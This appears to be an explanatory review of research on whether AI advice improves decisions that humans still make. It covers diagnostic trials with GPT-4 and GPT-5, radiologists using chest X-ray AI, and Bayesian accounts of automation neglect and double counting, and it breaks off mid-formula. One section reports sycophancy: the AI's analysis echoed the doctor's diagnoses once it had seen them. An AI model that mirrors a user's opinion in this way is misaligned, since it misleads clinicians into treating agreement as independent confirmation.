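# Can AI-generated information improve high-stakes decisions when a human still decides? Evidence from medical diagnosis and military use

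## What it takes for better information to become a better decision

AI systems now supply information for decisions that a person still makes. In a hospital, a program may mark a suspicious spot on a scan or estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate overnight. In a military headquarters, it may sort drone footage or rank possible targets. Software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions while a person makes the decision is called a decision-support system. In some tasks it is right more often than the person using it, but its accuracy alone does not determine whether that person makes better decisions.

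Researchers were comparing experts with statistical formulas long before today's AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of formulas. The formulas usually did as well or better. Grove and colleagues pooled a larger body of studies in 2000 and reached the same conclusion. Both works compare the accuracy of experts with that of fairly simple formulas. Neither covers what happens when the expert sees the machine's answer and may overrule it, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe as common in high-stakes fields.

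### Good information, good decisions

Information quality is how accurate, complete, current and timely information is when it reaches the person deciding. Decision quality is judged by whether the resulting choice is correct or by its results for the people affected. Schoeffer and colleagues measure only whether decisions are correct, which is enough for a laboratory task. In medical care, however, a correct diagnosis does not help the patient unless it leads to better treatment.

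For a yes-or-no question, accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The probability that a flagged patient is ill also depends on how common the disease is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand and an AI system with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. Among 100,000 people, the system flags 70 of the 100 who are ill and 999 of the 99,900 who are healthy. A flagged person is therefore ill with a probability of 70 in 1,069, or about 6.5%. If a doctor with the same error rates independently flags the same person, the probability rises to about 83%.

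A doctor who treats the first flag as near-proof makes a poor decision with decent information. The jump to 83% also holds only if the errors in the two judgements are independent. Treating a second reading of the same X-ray as independent confirmation is a mistake called correlation neglect.

Several things have to go right for better information to improve an outcome. For example, when a program reports a bleed on a brain scan, the report has to be correct and reach the doctor before they commit to a course of action. The doctor has to notice it among the shift's other alerts and give it the right weight against the examination and other tests. Someone then has to act on the conclusion, and the action has to help, which it will not do if no treatment works or if the bleed would have healed by itself. A failure at any of these steps can cancel the benefit of a more accurate reading. The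 same is true in a command post, where correctly identifying an aircraft does not help if the identification arrives after the missile has been launched.

People can give a machine's output too much weight or too little. Automation bias is accepting the output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, and automation neglect is giving it less weight than its accuracy warrants.

### Why an ideal decider cannot lose by knowing more

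Decision theory offers a fixed point from which to measure these failures. An ideal Bayesian decider holds a probability for every possibility, revises those probabilities correctly as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best expected result. Free information cannot lower the expected result of such a person. Suppose that, before the evidence arrives, the best action is to operate. The decider can still operate whatever the evidence turns out to be, and then the average result is exactly what it was before. The decider will switch only on evidence that makes another action look better. So the average can rise or stay where it is. (It is an average: sound evidence can still mislead in a particular case.)

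The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Amin and colleagues turn the argument into a piece of accounting. They define the value of a signal as the most that it could reduce expected loss if somebody used it perfectly. This value is never negative, since one can ignore the signal. Write H for what the human knows and A for the AI's output. The value that the AI adds to this particular human is

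v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

the value of both together minus the value of what the human had already. For squared error and related measures of loss, they then show that

gain from AI assistance = v(A | H) − penalty for misuse,

where the penalty measures how far the human's actual decisions stray from the ideal ones. When the penalty is larger than the added value, the human does worse with the AI than without it. Any loss must therefore come from how the human uses the information. The added value can also be tiny for an excellent AI system, for instance when it summarizes an X-ray that a specialist already reads well.

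It matters whether information is free. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a perfectly rational decision-maker who hears the AI's advice and can then gather more information, which takes time or effort. In its example, 10% of patients are severe cases, and treating one gains 3 points. Another 30% are low-risk, and treating one gains 1 point. Treatment harms the remaining 60%, and treating one loses 3 points. Leaving a patient untreated scores zero. Without AI, the doctor orders tests before deciding, and the final choices average 0.364 points.

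Adding an AI system that identifies severe cases without error lowers the average to 0.300, a loss of 17.6%. The doctor treats the cases it reports as severe. For other patients, treatment seems unwise and further testing no longer seems worthwhile, so the doctor does neither. As a result, some low-risk patients whom testing would have identified for treatment go untreated.

The loss still comes from how the doctor uses the advice. By the doctor's own standards this use is not a mistake, because the saved effort outweighs the loss, though patients may disagree. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, such harm cannot occur when the unknown has only two possible states but can occur when it has three. Most diagnoses involve more than two.

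### Human alone, AI alone, human with AI

To find out what the human and the AI each contribute, a study has to compare the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI. The result is called augmentation if the human with AI does better than the human alone, and complementarity if the human with AI also does better than the AI alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) is cautious about complementarity. It is a relative standard, so a weak doctor and a weak program can meet it and still perform poorly together. Nobody can measure it at the moment of decision, because calculating it requires the correct answers. It also leaves out how much time and attention the gain required.

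Calibrated reliance means that the human follows the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) takes the idea from Lee and See, who in 2004 defined appropriate reliance as trust that matches what a system can do.

A randomized trial is the most dependable way to make such comparisons. Researchers randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI, or patients to be treated with or without it. If doctors chose for themselves, the keener or more skilled ones might pick the AI, and researchers could not separate its effect from that of the doctors' enthusiasm or skill. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in results too large for chance is probably due to the AI. A trial with only these two groups can show augmentation, but not whether the human added anything to the AI, because it does not test the AI alone.

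### A hundred cases

Suppose a doctor and an AI system answer the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The doctor is right in 75 and the AI in 90. Both are right in 70, only the AI in 20, only the doctor in 5, and neither in 5. If the doctor keeps every answer the AI agrees with, the AI can change the doctor's decisions only in the 25 cases where they disagree.

Let the doctor adopt the AI's answer in a share p of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, call this share the reliance level. The expected score is

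70 + 20p + 5(1 − p) = 75 + 15p.

A doctor who ignores the AI scores 75, and one who always follows its advice scores 90. The score rises as the doctor trusts the AI more, but it never exceeds 90, so the doctor adds nothing to what the AI would achieve alone. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong will never, in expectation, outperform the AI.

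So the doctor has to discriminate. Let a be the share of the 20 AI-only cases in which the doctor accepts the AI's answer, and b the share of the 5 doctor-only cases in which the doctor holds firm. The score becomes

70 + 20a + 5b,

which beats the AI alone only if 20a + 5b exceeds 20. The ceiling is 95, because in five cases both have the same wrong answer.

| What the doctor does in the 25 disagreements | a | b | Score |
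|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 1 | 75 |
| Follows the AI in half of them, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 82.5 |
| Accepts 16 of the 20, holds firm in 4 of the 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90 |
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Accepts 18 of the 20, holds firm in 3 of the 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 91 |
| Judges every disagreement correctly | 1 | 1 | 95 |

The doctor who accepts the AI's answer in 16 disagreements and keeps their own in 4 settles four out of five correctly, which only matches the AI's accuracy when it works alone.

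Each correct overruling gains a case and each mistaken one loses a case, so more than half of the doctor's overrulings must be right to improve on the AI. Yet when the two disagree, the doctor is right only one time in five. The doctor therefore needs more than a feeling of being fairly sure, namely some way to recognize the few cases in which the usual odds do not hold. The doctor must also overrule rarely. Only five overrulings can be right, so a doctor who overrules ten or more times cannot do better than the AI alone. To do better, the doctor must accept the AI's answer in at least 91 of the 100 cases. For any AI that is 90% accurate, Schoeffer and colleagues put this minimum at just over 80%. It is higher in the example because the doctor shares half of the AI's errors and cannot catch those.

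A doctor who overrules the AI also has more to lose than to gain, since perfect judgement adds five correct cases to what the AI achieves alone and bad judgement can lose twenty. Augmentation is much easier to achieve. A doctor who blindly follows the AI in one disagreement out of ten already scores 76.5, which is better than the doctor would score without it.

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of work on AI systems that explain their output, calls the measures of a and b relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. It reports evidence that explanations affect the first but have no significant effect on the second. In the example, such an explanation would make the doctor accept more of the AI's good answers without helping the doctor reject its bad ones. The overall score can hide this, because the same gain in accuracy can come from accepting correct advice more often or from telling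 correct advice from incorrect advice better (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026).

Guo and colleagues separate two sources of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the cases contain enough clues to show who is right, the ideal doctor follows the AI in 20 of the 25 disagreements, or 80%. A doctor who follows it at the same rate but at random scores 87, eight below the ideal, and that whole shortfall is discrimination loss. Trusting the AI more could raise that doctor's score to 90 at most.

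In experiments, people who see an AI's predictions often decide better than they would alone, but worse than if they had copied the AI. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) analyses an experiment in which a flickering face was one of the clues. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the value that perfect use of all the information would have given. Unaided human decisions achieved about 15%, and decisions made with the AI's predictions about 30%.

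Yes-or-no cases also make it easier for the human to correct the AI, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two imaginary people who classify images into 1,000 possible categories with an AI's help. Both always accept the AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones, yet one scores 82% and the other 55%. The scores differ because each person must still find the right category after rejecting a wrong one, and one does so more often. A doctor who rejects a proposed diagnosis must also still find the right one.

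*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that any fixed rule for turning a human's and an AI system's probabilities into a yes or a no, such as siding with whichever is more confident, will in some settings do worse than the less accurate of the two. The only exceptions are rules that practically always defer to the same party. This holds even when both parties' probabilities are calibrated, so that what they call 70% likely happens 70% of the time. An AI system may be right in 95% of the cases in which it reports 95% confidence, but much less often in the subset of those cases where the doctor disagrees. A record of how past disagreements turned out would help, but doctors seldom have one.

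Under the theorem, the only arrangement that is always safe is for one party to decide by default and the other to step in only when certain. Being nearly certain is not enough, but a doctor who knows that the scan belongs to a different patient can safely overrule the AI.

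## Doctors given a language model for diagnosis

A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to produce written answers, so a doctor can give it a whole case in ordinary prose. Researchers usually test this help on vignettes, which are written patient cases used in place of real care. Doctors write their answers, and graders score them without knowing which doctors had access to the AI. Much of the debate about doctors and AI stems from one such trial from late 2023, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored far higher alone than doctors did with its help.

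### The GPT-4 trial of 2023

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 doctors, mainly through Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. About half were attendings, who practise independently, and the rest were residents, who are still training in a specialty. The researchers randomly gave half the doctors GPT-4, through ChatGPT Plus, in addition to the resources they normally consult, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only their usual resources. All the doctors had an hour to work through up to six case vignettes and were told to put quality ahead of finishing them all.

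Each case described a real patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results. The cases came from a set of 105 that researchers had compiled decades earlier to test diagnostic software. They had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have memorized them.

For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders gave one point for each plausible diagnosis and up to two each for the supporting findings, the opposing findings and the final choice. Most points were for reasoning, so a score of 76% does not mean a doctor diagnosed 76% of the patients correctly.

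The doctors' median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases, the gap was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also ran each case through GPT-4 three times with no doctor involved, and its median score was 92%. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without AI (interval 2 to 30).

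The trial found no clear evidence that access to GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnoses, and the doctors who had it did much worse than GPT-4 alone. Three chat transcripts were lost, but the other 22 show that those doctors all used GPT-4, so the gap was not simply due to doctors leaving it unopened.

The interval is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. Goh and colleagues sized the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it would probably have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of an answer that was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, so this could be due to chance.

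The 92% figure for GPT-4 alone comes from a secondary comparison and is based on only 18 answers. The researchers had refined their prompt in advance and gave GPT-4 the full case along with the questions. The doctors had no training in prompting and typed what they liked, so the advice they got from GPT-4 may have been worse than the 92% suggests.

Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting might close the gap, either through training or through prompts built into hospital software, but they did not test this. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later analysis of doctors' chat logs that somewhat weakens the case for better prompting. Some doctors pasted in the entire case, some copied parts of it, and others wrote their own summary or typed short searches. None of these habits was associated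 with higher scores. Because the doctors chose their own habits, the analysis cannot establish whether better prompting would help. Another possible explanation for the gap is that the doctors saw good advice and did not take it, which would be automation neglect. The 2023 trial could not show this because it did not record what the doctors thought before they consulted GPT-4.

### Why did GPT-4 help with treatment decisions?

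The same group ran a second trial at almost the same time and got a different result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 doctors five cases and asked what they would do for each patient. Such questions often have no single right answer. For instance, a 2-centimetre nodule found by chance on a lung scan may call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, or for repeated scans if the patient has a short time to live.

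Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. Doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case than the other doctors, who took eleven and a half minutes.

The scoring may explain part of the gain. Expert panels listed everything a good answer might include, and graders gave credit for each item without deducting points for wrong ones. Doctors could therefore add GPT-4's suggestions to their answers without risking a lower score. When doctors choose a final diagnosis, however, they have to give up their own answer to take the AI's. The researchers warn that the doctors with GPT-4 may have scored better merely by writing more.

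They also suggest that consulting GPT-4 worked as a "time out" in which doctors thought harder about the patient's circumstances. The trial cannot separate the effect of the extra time from that of the advice. Barone and colleagues point out that the two minutes might equally have been spent checking what GPT-4 had written.

GPT-4 may help with diagnosis as well as treatment. Some questions in the management cases asked for a diagnostic judgement, and the gain on those was 12.1 points, about twice the gain on the management questions. The intervals of the two trials also overlap, and a true benefit of, say, 5 points would fit both. The larger trial was better able to detect a benefit of that size.

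### Who gives an opinion first

Members of the same group then redesigned how doctors and AI work together. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) tested 70 doctors between December 2024 and January 2025, using the same vignettes and scoring as the 2023 diagnostic trial. The model was still GPT-4, with a long set of custom instructions.

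The doctor pasted the case into the system, which produced its own five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps. It could then combine both opinions in a table that marked each diagnosis as coming from the doctor, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. The doctor could question any of this in a chat before submitting final answers.

The researchers randomly assigned whether doctors used the AI first or second. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered first with the usual resources, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then kept or revised those answers. The AI-first doctors scored 85% on average and the AI-second doctors 82%, against 75% for doctors without AI. For the AI alone, the paper reports 90% in its summary and 87% in its results. Neither group did significantly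 worse than the AI alone. Doctors therefore did better with the AI than without it (augmentation), but there was no sign that they did better than the AI alone (complementarity).

The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% comes from the AI-second doctors' first answers, before they saw any AI output. This is a fair comparison for the AI-first group because doctors were randomly assigned to the two groups. The AI-second result compares the same doctors before and after, and part of their gain may come from looking at the case a second time. Doctors may also try less hard at first if they know they will get help, although 75% is almost exactly what unaided doctors scored in 2023.

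Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement, because GPT-4 alone did about as well as before. This is plausible, but they did not test the design against ordinary ChatGPT. The doctors in the later trial were also more likely to use a language model at least weekly (27 of 70, compared with 8 of 50 in 2023).

The order made no detectable difference to overall scores. The AI-first group was 3 points ahead (interval −1.7 to 7.6). AI-first doctors did better by 8.9% (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient but make up only 4 of the 19 points on the scale. In the AI-second group, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctor saw the AI's output.

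The order had a clearer effect on the AI. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. The researchers checked a sample of 58 cases after the trial. The AI's initial analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it already had the doctor's answers. Without them, its analysis contained all three diagnoses that a doctor had given for the same vignette in 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

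This tendency of language models to side with the user is known as sycophancy. A doctor who suspects lupus, tells the AI so and reads that it also suspects lupus has learned very little from this second opinion. Treating the agreement as independent confirmation is called correlation neglect. Nearly all the doctors in both groups said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses, and some of that confidence was probably unjustified in the AI-second group.

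A fairly simple remedy is for the software to analyse the case before it receives the doctor's opinion, and to show its result only after the doctor has committed to an answer. The two assessments are then independent.

### Has the gap closed with newer models?

A French-led trial of GPT-5 had a similar design. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, on up to ten difficult kidney cases. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, which they could accept or ignore. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

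Doctors without AI were correct in 37.2% of answers, doctors with AI in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone in 77.1%. The benefit is large, though the doctors without AI had no other reference material, unlike those in the 2023 trial.

The doctors answered before and after seeing GPT-5's suggestions, so the trial shows how they used the advice. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these (48%) but turned down the correct suggestion in the other 93, so they were too cautious. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

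The AI group gave about 272 answers. If the doctors had kept their 69 correct answers and accepted GPT-5's diagnosis in the 178 cases where it was right and they were wrong, they would have been correct about 91% of the time, well above GPT-5 alone. To achieve this complementarity, they would have had to be able to tell which suggestions to trust.

The trial also shows why before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Before seeing any suggestions, doctors in the AI group were correct in only 25.4% of answers, against 37.2% for the group without AI. The gap may be chance, or the AI group may have put less work into answers they knew they could revise. Their final 20-point lead over the other group is therefore a more trustworthy figure than their 32-point gain over their own first answers.

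| Trial | Model | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | about 11% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | about 91% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | custom GPT-4 | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 47–58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | custom GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
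| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | about 51% |

The last column divides the doctors' gain from using AI by the difference between the doctors' score alone and the AI's score alone. This ratio is a rough guide, because the trials used different cases and scales and some of the AI-alone scores are based on few answers. The gap between doctors using AI and the AI alone has not narrowed steadily as models have improved. It was 16 points in 2023, at most 8 in the redesigned GPT-4 trial and about 20 with GPT-5. Stronger models raise the doctors' scores, but they also score higher on their own.

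Training might help doctors keep up. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the university LUMS and his colleagues, reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 60 doctors who had all taken a course in using AI. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. This is the largest gain in any of these trials, and Bentegeac and colleagues take it as support for training. But because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much the course contributed. Trials that planted errors in the AI's answers have also found that bad advice can still mislead trained doctors.

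A larger trial, *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, gave GPT-4o to some of 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands and also found a significant improvement on vignettes. The evidence has therefore changed since 2023. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, still treats the first trial by Goh and colleagues as the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, and concludes that AI has not improved doctors' performance on this task. But the trials by Everett, Bentegeac and Qazi, which each found a clear benefit, had all appeared by the time his search ended in August 2026.

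In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions that general doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They later added a randomized study, which they ran in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, the most recent model in these studies. In it, 101 general doctors each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Plans scored higher for including the appropriate actions and leaving out the harmful ones, and errors that could cause severe harm counted most.

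The doctors did better with AI, but they scored lower than many AI systems alone. Some never opened the chat, and those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' own plans and GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it.

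Some of this shortfall may reflect what doctors write down. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it but didn't state it, and many of the missing items concerned counselling and follow-up. A busy doctor may leave out "tell the patient to come back if it gets worse", which a language model will include. The 92% from 2023 may have the same problem, because most of the points on that scale were for listing diagnoses and evidence. The kidney trial does not, because it scored only whether the right diagnosis was on a list of three. Doctors in that trial passed over the right diagnosis about half the time, even though it was on their screen.

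### How good is the AI alone?

The review *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a pooled analysis of 83 studies in which language models were right 52.1% of the time, about as often as doctors in training and 15.8 percentage points less often than experts. Those studies tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and other models of that period, so the figure is out of date.

Later systems do better, at least in ratings of their writing. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) tested CaBot, an AI system that writes the kind of case discussion that the *New England Journal of Medicine* commissions from an expert. Five internists compared CaBot's text with the expert's on 31 cases, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in only 26% of their judgements, below the 50% expected from guessing. They also rated CaBot higher for the quality of its diagnoses,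 its justifications, its citations and its ability to engage a learner. However, the internists were rating written discussions, which can be persuasive even when they are wrong.

Barone and colleagues describe a study in which 20 clinicians worked through 302 published cases using Google's medical system AMIE or ordinary search tools. The right diagnosis was among their top ten in 51.7% of cases with AMIE and 44.4% with search tools. In a 2026 study, specialists judged AMIE's treatment decisions to be no worse than those of 21 primary care doctors across 100 simulated patients, each followed over several visits.

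A system can score well on average and still make dangerous errors. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a vital test that the system never mentioned. Omissions are harder for a doctor to catch than wrong statements because the doctor sees nothing on the screen to question. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, so following even the weakest system's advice was safer.

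All of these results come from written or simulated cases, which probably make the AI look better than it would with real patients. Somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, decided which facts matter and put them in order. Deciding what to ask and what to test is a large part of diagnosis, and a vignette leaves most of it out. Vignettes also resemble the texts that language models learn from, and usually have one definite answer. When Wu and colleagues changed details that should not have affected the advice, every system did worse.

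Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which had similar findings. The models beat the human comparison group in only 33% of head-to-head tests, and they did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The review mixes old models with new ones, so it probably understates what the best models can do now. The effect of realism is harder to dismiss, and only studies with real patients can measure it. Two studies have tested language models in working clinics: *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) in Nairobi and *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* in Nigeria.

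## Radiologists given AI readings of chest X-rays

In the trial with kidney cases, doctors whose own diagnosis was wrong rejected about half of GPT-5's correct suggestions, but that count doesn't show why. An experiment with radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, comes closer to explaining it. The radiologists estimated how likely each finding was, with and without AI, so the researchers could compare how much the AI's output changed those estimates with how much it should have.

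Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists were no more accurate on average when given readings from an AI system, even though the system was more accurate than most of them. The study first appeared as a working paper in 2023, and the trial took place between January and May 2022, according to a public registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023). The AI system, CheXpert, is from 2019, so its accuracy doesn't show how accurate today's systems are. The way people combine a machine's reading with their own may have changed less.

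### How the experiment worked

The 227 radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. Most worked for companies that read images remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were staff of VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. CheXpert, which was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, gave a probability for each possible finding on a list.

CheXpert used only the X-ray, but a radiologist usually also has the patient's history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. If the X-ray shows a cloudy patch on the lung, which may be fluid, pus or blood, a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. The researchers therefore showed radiologists the X-ray alone, with the AI's output, with the history, or with both.

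One group of 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions. The 33 in Vietnam read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget what they had seen. Another 35 read X-rays from 50 patients, first without AI and then with it. Before starting, all of the radiologists learned how well CheXpert had performed in earlier research and looked at 50 examples of its output.

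Most chest findings have no definitive test. Only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can show that a heart is enlarged, for example. The researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York to read every case along with the patient's history, and counted a finding as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with five experts, who could all be wrong about the same case. The main results held when the researchers kept only the cases on which the experts clearly favored one answer.

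### More accurate than most radiologists, but no help on average

The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. The researchers scored radiologists and the AI by the chance that they would give a higher probability of a finding to a randomly chosen patient who had it than to one who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI, CheXpert, scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have scored 0.88, higher than the AI alone.

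When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average distance between its answers and theirs shrank by 18.3%, but their distance from the expert standard did not change significantly. Seeing the patient's history reduced their distance from that standard by 4.0%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer per patient with the AI. Digital Health Insights' *Does AI matter if human clinicians ignore it?* (2023) presented the result as doctors disregarding the AI, although their answers had moved closer to the AI's.

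Average accuracy did not change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing CheXpert's output made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle range. The output also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure on their own and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that the finding was absent. Very few cases had an AI probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how radiologists respond to confident positive readings.

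An ideal decider would have lost nothing on average, so the losses had to come from how the radiologists used the AI.

### Underweighting the AI and counting the film twice

To find the errors, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist with an ideal Bayesian who had the same information. The comparison is easiest in odds. A probability of 75% is odds of 3:1, and new evidence multiplies the odds by the number of times more likely that evidence is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and the researchers gave each part a weight:

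log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

An ideal Bayesian has b = d = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new. Automation neglect here means that b is smaller than d. Correlation neglect means counting the AI's evidence at full strength, including the part that the radiologist has already seen on the X-ray. (The researchers call it signal dependence neglect, because their version covers any kind of statistical dependence.)

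The researchers estimated what an ideal Bayesian would have believed about each patient, since this can't be observed directly. They trained a statistical model to predict the experts' verdict from a radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's. They then checked which account of how radiologists update their beliefs best matched the probabilities that the same radiologists gave for the same patients when they had the AI's readings.

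In the version that best fitted the data, radiologists made both errors, giving the AI's evidence too little weight and ignoring its overlap with their own reading. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading, so AI evidence that should have tripled the odds raised them by only a third. Versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted much worse. These results are less certain than the average effects because the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance, and because it assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything the radiologist and the AI both took from the X-ray.

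Correlation neglect can lead to a wrong decision even when the AI makes no mistake. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and the findings on the X-ray are three times as likely with the disease as without it. The probability of disease is then 75%. An AI system detects the same findings and also reports a ratio of 3:1. This adds no new information, so the probability is still 75%. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent multiplies the ratios, gets odds of 9:1 and believes the probability is 90%. If the threshold for treatment is 80%, the radiologist will wrongly treat the patient.

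With the weights the researchers estimated, the same reader would reach odds of about 3.5:1, a probability of 78%, and would not treat. Automation neglect partly offsets double counting here. Training that taught radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them to allow for the fact that they and the AI read the same film, would move this reader's estimate back towards 90%.

Automation neglect alone cannot explain the harm in the experiment. A radiologist who only underweights the AI still adjusts in the right direction, though too little, and that is better than not adjusting at all. Correlation neglect can shift a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a cloudy area in the lung, a radiologist looks at a film and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI reports 30%. Since 30% is three times the usual rate, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence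 raises the estimate to 72%. But the AI's estimate comes from the same film and is lower than the radiologist's, which is if anything a reason to go below 40%. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of error. When the AI reported between 20% and 60%, their average probability went up, while an ideal Bayesian's would have gone down.

The researchers estimate that radiologists who double counted, by treating the AI's reading as independent of their own, would be pushed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI moved radiologists 4.2 percentage points further from the expert standard. In another 25.1%, double counting pushed in the right direction and could not overshoot, and the AI moved them 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, it pushed in the right direction but could overshoot, and they ended up 3.2 points further away. Weighted by how often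 they occurred, these effects almost cancel.

People in other professions may make different mistakes. Alex Moehring, one of the experimenters, described a similar study of fact-checkers in an interview with Krass (*Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, 2025). The fact-checkers also underused the AI, but mainly because they overrated their own information. The radiologists judged the value of their own readings about right but undervalued the AI's.

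### When does double counting make assistance harmful?

Amin and colleagues have since worked out a general condition. They treat the evidence about a case as a large pool of small clues. The human and the AI each have some of these clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. Precision, τ, measures how much someone knows and grows with the number of clues. It is τ₀ for what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H for the human's clues and τ_A for the AI's. The task is to estimate a quantity, and the loss is the squared error.

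A human working alone has an expected loss of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). A human who sees the AI's estimate and treats it as independent has an expected loss of

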